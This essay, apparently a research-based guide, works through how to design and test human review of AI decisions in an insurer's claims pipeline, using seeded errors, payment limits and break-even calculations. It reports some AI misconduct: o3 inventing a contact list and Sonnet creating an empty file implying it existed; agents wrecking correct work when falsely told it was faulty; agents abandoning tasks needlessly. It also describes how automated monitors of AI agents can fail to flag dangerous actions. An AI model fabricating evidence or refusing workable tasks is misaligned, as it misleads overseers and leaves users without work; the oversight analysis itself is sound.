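The drawback of dividing the work between two reviewers is that each error gets only one check. With the documents on screen, two reviewers who each check everything would miss 3.3 of the day's 60 errors, assuming a 10% miss rate and high dependence. Two who divide the work and still miss 10% would let through 6. To match 3.3, they would have to reduce their miss rates to 5.5%, which is possible if each reviewer has fewer questions and more time per question. Dividing the work can also leave some errors unchecked. If neither reviewer is assigned to check who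 owns the damaged car, each may assume that the other does it.

A written record of the review helps only if the reviewer has done her own thinking. Stein warns that when the record only repeats the AI's reasoning, the review keeps its form but becomes less effective. A short note of what she compared and where she found it is harder to write without checking.

The person in the loop also needs enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are on average less likely to be valid. An examiner has to find a reason to refuse an application, so having too little time favours approval.

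Screens can favour approval too. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of a system where approval takes one click but rejection takes several steps or a written justification. It also covers whether the reviewer can pause the process, request more information or reverse a completed action. Asking for the same short note with either decision would remove the difference in effort.

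Making it easier for reviewers to refuse work will probably increase false rejections, which can do more harm when an AI agent acts on them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks. In every scored run, the agent was told that correct work was faulty. Some agents then damaged the work while trying to fix a problem that didn't exist. They did so more often with work they had just completed than with work backed by saved evidence. A reviewer who sends a claim back should therefore name the fault and point to the document that shows it. The pipeline should also keep the original version until somebody has confirmed the correction.

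### Limiting what one approval can do

A payment is easiest to undo before the money leaves. Reid and colleagues recommend allowing time to cancel actions and saving checkpoints the system can return to. They do not measure how much harm this prevents, but an insurer can estimate it by counting the mistakes that staff find within a day or two. An overnight hold helps only if somebody checks the payments before they go out. Claimants have little reason to report an overpayment, though they will quickly report an underpayment.

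Small batches limit the damage from faults that nobody expected. Suppose the insurer tries a new version of the model on 50 claims and has staff assess all 50 from the documents. If a fault affects 5% of claims, the chance that at least one of the 50 will show it is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92.3%. If it affects 1% of claims, the chance is only 39.5%, so one clean batch is weak evidence that the version is safe.

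People can also review related items together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. A reviewer who sees twelve invoices from one garage side by side may notice padding that no single invoice would show. But the reviewer can then release all twelve with one careless click, so a batch should be no larger than a person will actually read.

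Limits on payments reduce the possible loss from an error even before anyone notices it. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, 1,000 payments a day and two days before anyone spots a fault, the insurer could lose up to $10 million. A separate daily limit of $1.5 million reduces the maximum to $3 million. The limit per payment also needs to cover all payments to one person over some period, or a claimant could split a large claim into small ones. After a storm, honest claims may exceed the daily limit, so someone needs the authority to raise it.

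Requiring a second person for every payment would take staff time from the claims that need it most. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. A second approval makes most sense for irreversible actions with high stakes. If the insurer overpays a garage it uses every week, it can deduct the money from the next bill, but a large cash settlement is much harder to recover.

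The pipeline also needs a default for claims that no reviewer answers. If they go through after a day, an overloaded review team has the same effect as no review. Holding them until someone answers at least makes the overload visible.

Delaying payment can also do harm. Suppose that 6% of claims are wrong and that a late review catches 90% of those. Holding a claim then prevents an average loss of 0.06 × 0.90 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from a wrong payment, and causes an average harm of 0.94 × *h*, where *h* is the harm from delaying a correct one. Holding is better if *L* is more than about 17 times *h*. That is likely for a dented door but may not be for a family whose house has burned down, so the insurer could release a small emergency payment and hold the rest.

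AI agents can also stop too soon. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that were told to proceed only if a condition held. They abandoned the request even though they had a tool that could check the condition. An agent should therefore try the checks available to it before falling back on a safe default.

### Tracing and withdrawing an error

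Some errors will be discovered only after payment. To find out what else they affected, the insurer needs to know the *provenance* of each fact, meaning who or what supplied it, when, and from which document.

Reid and colleagues describe an error that spread among four AI agents in mid-2025. The agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a chat. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A label showing that Sonnet had created the file and had no source for it would have made the mistake easier to see.

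Suppose a clerk at an insurer typed a wrong date in January. Staff have to trace the date back to its source to correct one claim, but to withdraw the error they also have to trace it forwards to every decision that relied on it. Similarly, if a clerk used an outdated price list for two months, links from the list to the affected claims would let the insurer reopen only those claims. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting single outputs in real time and watching results across many cases to redesign the system. The traced claims serve both purposes, because staff can correct each one and may also find that the form still offers the old list.

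The insurer should record separately whether someone approved a claim and whether someone checked it against the documents, because a claim can have a known source and a reviewer's approval and still be false.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train models on people's approvals only if they audit those approvals against independent measures of review quality. An insurer, for example, could train only on claims that staff assessed from the documents without seeing the model's recommendation. It would have far fewer examples and would need to choose the claims at random, because a model trained only on disputed claims would learn little about ordinary ones.

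### When more procedure makes the work worse

Many of these safeguards add steps to somebody's work, which can backfire. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, working in 194 pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company, with access to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

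Of the pairs with the protocol, 26.8% produced no document, compared with 4.1% of the other pairs. The documents from the protocol pairs scored an average of 10.68 out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the others. Missing documents could have distorted this comparison, but the protocol pairs scored at least 3.3 points lower even under extreme assumptions about those documents.

The design has serious weaknesses. All the pairs with the protocol worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. Tiredness alone probably can't explain the gap, which is about three times the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research. The afternoon group also scored no worse on a later individual task, although more than half of them handed nothing in. But technical problems in the afternoon could have contributed to the gap.

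An AI model graded the documents, and it favoured long ones. Pairs without the protocol averaged 740 words, compared with 454 for pairs with it. Adjusting for length reduced the gap in scores from 4.96 points to 3.34. That may be too large a correction, since writing less could be one of the ways the protocol did harm. Human graders, who did not know which group had written each document, also gave the protocol group lower scores, although they often disagreed about individual documents.

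Of the 62 protocol pairs with usable information, 23 could not follow the protocol because they could not meet online. The pairs that met and used Copilot together still scored lower than the free pairs (12.5 against 17.2), but they were not a random selection.

The experiment measured written plans, not error checking, so it does not show that a two-person approval lets more wrong payments through. Its clearest warning is that a check requiring two people at the same time can fail because they never meet. Staff with a deadline may then find a way around the check. The claims office can avoid this by letting the second person work later and alone. Farach and colleagues advise organisations to pilot such protocols before using them widely.

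### The claims pipeline redesigned

The insurer could change its pipeline as follows. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Change | Error it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The form tests policy numbers, dates and amounts | Typing errors and impossible values | About 20 needless queries a day |
| The model can return a claim with a query | Implausible entries that break no rule | Clerk's time and some delay |
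| Software tests each recommendation against fixed rules | Model errors about dates, limits and payees | Upkeep whenever policies change |
| Claims under $200 that pass every rule skip review | Rushed review of larger claims | A few small wrong payments |
| The reviewer types the amount and date from the documents before seeing the recommendation | Clerk's misreadings; approval without reading | 150 seconds per claim for the whole review |
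| Payments wait overnight, with a limit on the daily total | Errors noticed late; one fault repeated in many claims | A day's delay; extra work after storms |
| A second person checks large cash settlements | Expensive errors that the reviewer misses | 200 minutes a day |
| Unanswered claims wait and go to a manager after two days | Payment without review | Late payment of some correct claims |
| The clerk marks the source of each of the four fields | Errors found after payment | About two hours a day, at two seconds per field |
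| Only claims assessed from the documents enter training data | Approved errors that the next model would learn | About 300 examples a month instead of 20,000 |

Suppose the form and the model's queries stop 4 of the clerk's 10 errors, and the fixed rules stop 10 of the model's 50. That leaves 46 of the day's 60 errors. The 300 claims that skip review contain 4 of them, which cost the insurer at most $800. The other 700 claims contain 42, and reviewers who miss 10% let about 4 through. The insurer then makes about 8 wrong payments a day instead of 15, and half of them are small.

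The five reviewers have a combined 2,100 minutes a day. At 2.5 minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 claims would take 2,500 minutes. Reviewing only the 700 larger claims takes 1,750 minutes and leaves 350. Half an hour of practice for each reviewer uses 150 of those minutes and produces the month's 300 training examples. Some of the practice claims should come from the 300 smaller claims that skip review, since nobody would otherwise look at them.

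In the remaining 200 minutes, a second person can spend ten minutes on each of 20 large cash settlements. If 6% of these are wrong and the first reviewer misses 10% of the errors, she approves a wrong settlement about every 8 working days. If the second person only rereads the same file after seeing her approval, and dependence is high, the insurer pays a wrong settlement about every 15 working days. If he works independently, for example by calling the repair firm without knowing her decision, it pays one about every 83 working days.

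The insurer would need seven reviewers instead of five to review every claim and keep the practice and second approvals. The two extra people would prevent fewer than four small wrong payments a day, worth at most $720.

The 10% miss rate is the least certain number in this calculation. If the model's recommendation sways reviewers as much as the robot's marks swayed the students in the circuit-board experiment, the miss rate would rise to 29%. The redesigned pipeline would then make about 16 wrong payments a day, and the original about 25.

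## Testing the human check while the pipeline runs

The insurer's ordinary records don't include the errors its reviewers overlook, so it can't tell from them whether reviewers miss 10% of errors, as the redesign assumes, or nearly three times as many. It has to measure the miss rate repeatedly during normal work, because reviewers can get worse over time.

### Two explanations for a high approval rate

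Suppose 700 claims go to review each day and 6% of them are wrong. Reviewers miss 10% of the wrong ones and send back 2% of the correct ones, so they approve about 93% of all claims. Some months later, they approve 97%.

An approval rate of 97% could mean that the model has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading most claims. If only 1% of claims are now wrong and the reviewers work as before, they approve 97% of claims, and less than one wrong claim a day gets past them. They also approve 97% if 6% of claims are still wrong but they read only four in ten and approve the rest unread. In that case they miss 64% of the errors, and about 27 wrong claims a day get through.

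A *seeded error* is an item the insurer knows is wrong and puts in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Reviewers who still read everything would miss about 2 of 20 seeded errors, and those who read four claims in ten would miss about 13. The insurer doesn't need to know how accurate the model is, because it knows that all 20 items are wrong.

### How to plant an error

The best seeded errors copy real ones found through earlier audits or complaints. Experienced staff should vet each one, because a reviewer who passes a debatable error may have made a reasonable judgement. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws in research designs, describes a suitable procedure. The researchers insert one realistic flaw into a published design. People see both versions side by side and choose the sounder one, then learn what the flaw is and rate the flaw as valid,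 ambiguous or invalid. An insurer could use only the errors that its assessors rate as valid.

Some seeded errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers checked ten psychology papers planted with 100 errors, and reports that creating good errors required deleting text as well as changing it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study's main measure was calculated. In a claims summary, the equivalent is leaving out the clause that excludes flood damage.

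The seeded error must also get past the software, because if the insurer's fixed rules would flag the claim, the result measures those rules rather than the reviewer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that passed the checks.

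Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when or in which claims. If claims with planted errors make up 2% of the queue, the team sees 14 a day and each of the five reviewers sees about three. At 2.5 minutes each, these claims take up 35 minutes of the team's reviewing time a day. The redesigned pipeline left reviewers no spare time, so about 14 more small claims a day would have to skip review.

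A seeded claim must never lead to a payment, even if a reviewer approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a proposed action from approval through to its lasting effects, and checking that a rejection blocks every path. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. It is equally important to keep seeded claims out of the archive of precedents and the training data, where they would create the errors the test was meant to detect. It is safest to use copies of old claims with invented claimants. If the insurer alters a live claim instead, someone has to review the true version afterwards.

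Seeded errors measure only misses, so the insurer also needs to check for false rejections. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows why, using language models as overseers. When the models were given a detailed record of how the work had been done, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to 0%, but their false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false rejections. A test with seeded errors alone would have shown an improvement. The insurer can mix in claims it knows are correct, or have a second person recheck a sample of the claims reviewers send back.

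For each seeded error, the insurer should record its type, the time of day, how many claims the reviewer had already handled, the day's claim volume and her length of service. Repeating the test under different conditions can show whether she misses more errors late in a shift, on busy days or after years in the job.

### The precedent in airport X-ray screening

For decades, airports have planted errors in live work using *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. On its own page, *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the supplier QinetiQ describes the system as a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in the UK, which it says it has supported for over 20 years.

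*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these scores, covers about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 security screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately showed whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examined the bag again without the false image.

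To find out whether projection scores reflect real ability, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also passed more covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the projection score multiplied the odds of passing by nearly 1.5, which would take a screener from 79% to about 85%. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the projected threats. The scores are therefore safer for comparing people or periods than for estimating what share of real threats a screener would find.

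The scores also became less informative as they rose, because a test can't separate good screeners from average ones when nearly all of them find nearly every image. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. They could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, which is a good reason for an insurer to retire its seeded claims regularly.

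Projection may also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports letter-search experiments that mixed 50 extra trials with known targets into a session in which targets were rare. In one experiment, people found 75.6% of the session's other targets, compared with 68.0% in a session without the extra trials. False alarms did not increase significantly. When all the extra trials showed the same one of two possible targets, however, people became no better at finding the other. An insurer that seeds only wrong amounts should therefore not expect its reviewers to notice more missing exclusions.

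The same paper cites research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the airports may have differed in other ways. US performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how much the system helps at US airports.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If a reviewer's true miss rate is *p*, and the seeded errors are independent and equally hard, the chance that she misses none of *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a perfect score, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a score 5% of the time:

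*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

With 30 seeded errors and no misses, this gives 9.5%. A perfect score on 30 items therefore still allows a miss rate of about 10%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the insurer needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or 59 seeded errors without a miss. This is a severe test. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 2% would pass it only about 30% of the time. The insurer could allow one miss, but it would then need 93 seeded errors to support the same claim.

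Detecting a change takes more. To compare miss rates of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> in two periods, with an average of *p̄*, the number of seeded errors in each period is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 200 seeded errors in each period, while a rise from 10% to 15% requires nearly 700.

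At 14 a day, the insurer's team reaches 200 in about three working weeks, while one reviewer needs more than three months. Comparing mornings with afternoons takes 400 in all, or about six weeks. The insurer should also avoid dividing the results too finely. If it compares 20 pairs of subgroups at this level, it should expect one pair to differ by chance.

Ranking individual reviewers is a separate problem, because it depends on how much they differ from one another. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has

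*r<sub>k</sub>* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first half-year of their data, 93 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 159 threats per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when scores were higher and closer together. If the same numbers applied, the insurer, which gives each reviewer about 56 seeded errors a month, would need three to six months of results before it could fairly treat one reviewer differently from another.

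### What other signals can hide

Most review software already records the time spent on each item. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. Review times may also fall because reviewers have had practice, but if a proper review takes 2.5 minutes and a reviewer approves a claim in eight seconds, she has not compared it with the documents. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the screen may have been open while she did something else.

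Reviewers' confidence and visible activity can also mislead. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were often very confident while missing defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others misread evidence of it, but a log of their clicks would have recorded both as activity.

The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, is useful when the insurer knows roughly how often the model is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the override rate with the model's error rate, on the principle that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Under the assumptions above, a reviewer who handles 140 claims a day should send back about ten, and a day with none would be alarming. But a reviewer who sent back 7% of claims at random would have a normal override rate and miss 93% of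 the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

Scoring reviewers on how often they agree can reward carelessness. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors and reject 2% of correct claims would agree on about 95% of the queue, while two who approved everything without reading it would agree on all of it.

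Auditors can look directly for real errors by rechecking claims that reviewers have approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the person agreed with the machine, and requiring people to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Such an audit is slow because missed errors are rare. If reviewers miss 10% of the errors, only about 4 of the 649 claims they approve each day are wrong. An auditor would have to reopen about 1,500 approved claims to find ten missed errors, which at ten minutes each takes 250 hours. Seeding 100 errors would produce ten misses in about four hours of reviewers' work.

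Audits are still worth some of that time, because they can find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. An auditor who reopens a few claims a day, without knowing what the reviewer decided, can supply new examples for the seeded set.

### Deciding in advance what a bad result triggers

If managers choose a threshold after seeing the results, they can explain away a bad week. Airports set theirs beforehand. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a set level, and US screeners are judged against a monthly standard. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

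One miss does not justify retraining, since even a good reviewer misses some errors. The insurer's team sees 70 seeded errors a week and usually misses 10% of them, or about 7. At that rate, it would miss 13 or more in only about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the miss rate had doubled, it would miss that many in about two weeks out of three. An alert at 13 or more misses a week would therefore give few false alarms and still detect a doubling fairly quickly, provided that the 10% comes from a large number of earlier tests.

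When to halt payments depends on how much loss the insurer can bear. If 42 wrong claims reach the reviewers each day and the insurer can tolerate paying 12 of them, the highest acceptable miss rate is 29%, or 20 of the week's 70 seeded errors.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The team misses 13 or more of 70 in a week | Check that the seeded errors were fair, then look for a pattern by hour, load and type |
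| Misses increase late in a shift or on busy days | Cut the load, shorten sessions or rotate staff |
| Nearly everyone misses the same type of error | Change what the screen shows before retraining anyone |
| One reviewer misses 11 or more of 56 in a month | Give her more seeded errors and a test without the model; retrain her if the result holds |
| The team misses 20 or more of 70 in a week | Halt payments and have rested staff recheck recent approvals |
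| A seeded claim leads to a payment | Stop seeding until the fault is fixed |

With five reviewers, the monthly limit of 11 would wrongly flag about one person a year, so the first response to a flag should be more testing. Reducing the workload comes early in the table because training can't give a reviewer more time. Turan's simulation of an overloaded reviewer supports this order.

### Objections to planting errors

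Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this with 83 screeners and 600 projected images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. Screeners found these threats more easily, but the effect on the overall score was small. The researchers calculate that without such flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

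That result covers only visible flaws in the images. The larger gap between projection scores and covert tests suggests that planted threats can be too easy in other ways. An insurer's seeded miss rate therefore probably understates how often its reviewers miss real errors. The insurer can check this by comparing how often reviewers catch seeded and real errors of the same type, using its audits to count the real ones they missed.

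Another objection is that seeding makes errors more common and so changes the behaviour it measures. Suppose the model improves until only 5 of the 700 reviewed claims are wrong. Adding 14 seeded errors raises the share of wrong items from 0.7% to 2.7%. Signal detection theory predicts that a reviewer with the sensitivity assumed earlier, 2.56, who adjusts her criterion to minimise her total mistakes, would miss 55% of errors instead of 74%. She would catch about one more real error a day and wrongly send back about two more correct claims.

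That would be a good trade for most insurers, and the letter-search experiments suggest that the extra false rejections may not appear. But if seeding makes reviewers more alert, the measured miss rate applies only while seeding continues. An insurer that stopped after one good month would then have a higher miss rate than it had measured.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may take the system's feedback that a bag contains no projected threat to mean that the bag is safe. They consider covert tests necessary too, both for this reason and because projection tests only how screeners read X-ray images, not how they search by hand. A claims reviewer could likewise start to treat every suspicious claim as a test. The insurer can counter this by also telling reviewers when they catch real errors.

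The most serious objection concerns the people being tested. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer who fears punishment for missing seeded errors can protect herself by sending back anything doubtful, or by warning colleagues about the test claims she recognises. Some airports do reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

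Individual scores can also misplace blame. If the insurer doubles the number of claims and misses rise, a management decision is the cause, but the misses count against individual reviewers. In a 2026 opinion column in Business Today, a partner at the consulting firm KPMG recommends using such measures "developmentally rather than punitively". The insurer could report results for the whole team, show each reviewer her own, and give managers individual scores only when there are enough seeded errors to support a conclusion. These limits would reduce the incentive to cheat, although the surveillance would remain.

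### Oversight as a control that needs its own evidence

Rules often require human oversight without any check on whether people can perform it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not carry out the functions these policies assigned to them.

Some frameworks published in 2026 instead ask for evidence that the human check works. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control to validate along with the rest of the workflow. A company first scores an agent's risk as if there were no controls, multiplying a rating for the agent's autonomy by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand and how they could affect patients.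 In one example, an agent that plans and runs analyses of disease data scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which counts as high risk. People approve its work at four points, but the company can't use those approvals to lower the initial score.

Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Validation therefore has to test whether the reviewer can still see a failure when they are supposed to step in. The claims reviewer who saw only the summary would have failed this test. A reviewer at the end of the process may be able to reject an implausible recommendation but not see that the agent left out a source earlier.

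*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that organisations periodically test how many seeded faults reviewers catch without the machine's help, and track their catch rate in ordinary work. The unaided test would help an insurer distinguish a reviewer who has lost the skill from one who still has it but no longer checks.

There is little evidence that these proposals work. Burugupalli and colleagues developed VITAL from published sources and interviews with 18 experts, and describe its multipliers as illustrative. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in systems built on language models, finds that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. Gaube and colleagues set a more demanding standard, that oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A low miss rate on seeded claims is only indirect evidence of that, because a reviewer may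 catch an error after the money has been sent, or catch only errors that do little harm.

Where the insurer inserts the seeded errors also determines what it learns. If it puts them straight into the review queue, it tests the reviewers but not the software that selects the claims they see. The difference is much larger where people see only a tiny share of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If the monitors fail to flag a dangerous action, or the selection leaves it out, reviewers never see it and their miss rate is irrelevant. To measure the whole check, a company has to plant errors in the agents' work before the monitors check it, then count how often anyone stops them.

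## Deciding whether to keep, move or remove a human check

To work out whether its reviewers' check is worth keeping, an insurer needs to know their miss rate, how often the AI is wrong, and how much each error costs. Even a careful reviewer can do more harm than good when the AI is almost always right. If each error is expensive, a reviewer who catches only half of them may still save a great deal of money.

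### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* her false rejection rate. Each missed error costs *L*, each false rejection costs *R*, and reviewing one item costs *c*. Compared with no check at all, the review adds an average value per item of

*e*(1 − *m*)*L* − (1 − *e*)*fR* − *c*.

Suppose *L* and *R* are both 1 and the reviewer's time is free. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer misses 10% of errors and rejects 1% of correct outputs, the check adds 0.05 × 0.90 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0355 per item. In 1,000 items, she removes 45 errors and rejects about 10 correct outputs.

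A better AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Because errors are rare, she misses 30% of them, and her check changes the share of correct outputs by 0.005 × 0.70 − 0.995 × 0.01, or about −0.0065. In 1,000 items, she removes 3.5 errors but spoils about 10 correct outputs, which raises the number of faulty results from 5 to more than 11.

Unequal losses can reverse this result. If the loss from a missed error is ten times the loss from a false rejection, the same check adds 0.035 − 0.00995, or about +0.025. It breaks even at a ratio of about 2.8. In a claims office the ratio is usually far higher, because a false rejection causes some rework and delay, while a missed error costs the office the whole overpayment. But if the reviewer can rewrite outputs and nobody checks her changes, *R* may be as large as *L*.

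*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from documents. If *q* is the probability that a figure is correct and *r<sub>H</sub>* the probability that it is wrong after review, review pays when

*q* < 1 − *r<sub>H</sub>* − *c*/*L*.

This matches the break-even rule if *R* equals *L* and *r<sub>H</sub>* covers the errors the reviewer misses and those she introduces, so that *r<sub>H</sub>* = *em* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The paper lists introduced errors among the things a practical model may need to add. Leaving them out here would make the check on the better AI seem to help. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) goes further and assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that reviewers are always right. Review is then worthwhile whenever *eL* is greater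 than *c*, and a designer who relied on this rule would send people too much work.

Some invented costs show how the rule applies to the insurer's redesigned pipeline. A reviewer costs $40 an hour, so a review of 2.5 minutes costs $1.67. A false rejection costs $50, and a wrong payment on a claim above $200 costs an average of $1,000. If 6% of claims above $200 are wrong, and reviewers have a miss rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 2%, the check prevents $54.00 in wrong payments per claim. Subtracting $0.94 for false rejections and $1.67 for the reviewer's time leaves a gain of about $51. Among the claims under $200, only 4 in 300 are wrong. Even if each of those errors cost the full $200, the insurer would lose about 25 cents on every claim it reviewed, so it was right to let these claims skip review.

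Solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate at which a check still pays:

*m* = 1 − ((1 − *e*)*fR* + *c*) / (*eL*).

The break-even miss rate is 0.5% for the small claims, which no reviewer is likely to achieve, and 96% for the larger ones. A reviewer who missed half the errors in the larger claims would therefore still earn her salary, but the insurer could not rely on her alone, because the highest miss rate it can tolerate is 29%. Breaking even also shows only that the check is better than nothing. A cheaper control might catch the same errors, and *e* should count only the errors that would otherwise reach the reviewer.

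### Whether people improve on the AI alone

Few organisations know all the quantities in the rule, but many researchers have compared people, AI systems and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.23).

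The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both where people were better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. Its help raised people's accuracy at identifying birds from 81% to 90%. It also raised their accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, but this was still lower than the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

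Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, so results with newer systems might have been different. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern, with people using AI doing better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

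The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace. Results were better when the person and the AI did separate parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test.

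Neither analysis is enough to justify an insurer dismissing its reviewers, because most of the underlying experiments measured accuracy, speed or quality, not the consequences of each kind of mistake. A reviewer who prevents two large overpayments but wrongly returns five correct claims lowers the pipeline's accuracy and still saves money. However, the results undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good AI necessarily improves the output.

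People may also cancel the benefit of a stronger model. In a trial at Yale, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, each working with one of 13 language models or with none. Expert graders scored the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged about 4.35, but the power of their model made no detectable difference.

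Merali also had the models' own answers graded. The weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7, so the people who used them improved on the models' answers. The best models scored above 6, and the people who used them handed in worse answers than the models produced alone.

In the blog post *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026) describes the participants in Merali's trial as reviewers who edited strong work back towards the average. He suggests that reviewers remove unfamiliar structure and soften direct judgements until the work looks like what they are used to. That may happen in offices, but Merali's participants did the task themselves with a chatbot's help and were not given a finished answer to check. Some may have used the model for only part of the work, or told it too little about the task.

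The trial is therefore good evidence that access to a strong model does not guarantee strong work. It does not measure the false rejection rate of someone who can only approve an output or return it with a reason. An employer who lets reviewers rewrite AI output freely should still take the trial as a warning and have some of the edited and unedited versions graded blind.

### Moving people to the items that need them

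An organisation can also keep its reviewers but send them only some of the work. How well this works depends on whether the AI's errors can be told apart from its correct answers, which an accuracy score does not show.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases, aiming for the system and reviewer together to get 76% correct, and tested it on the other half.

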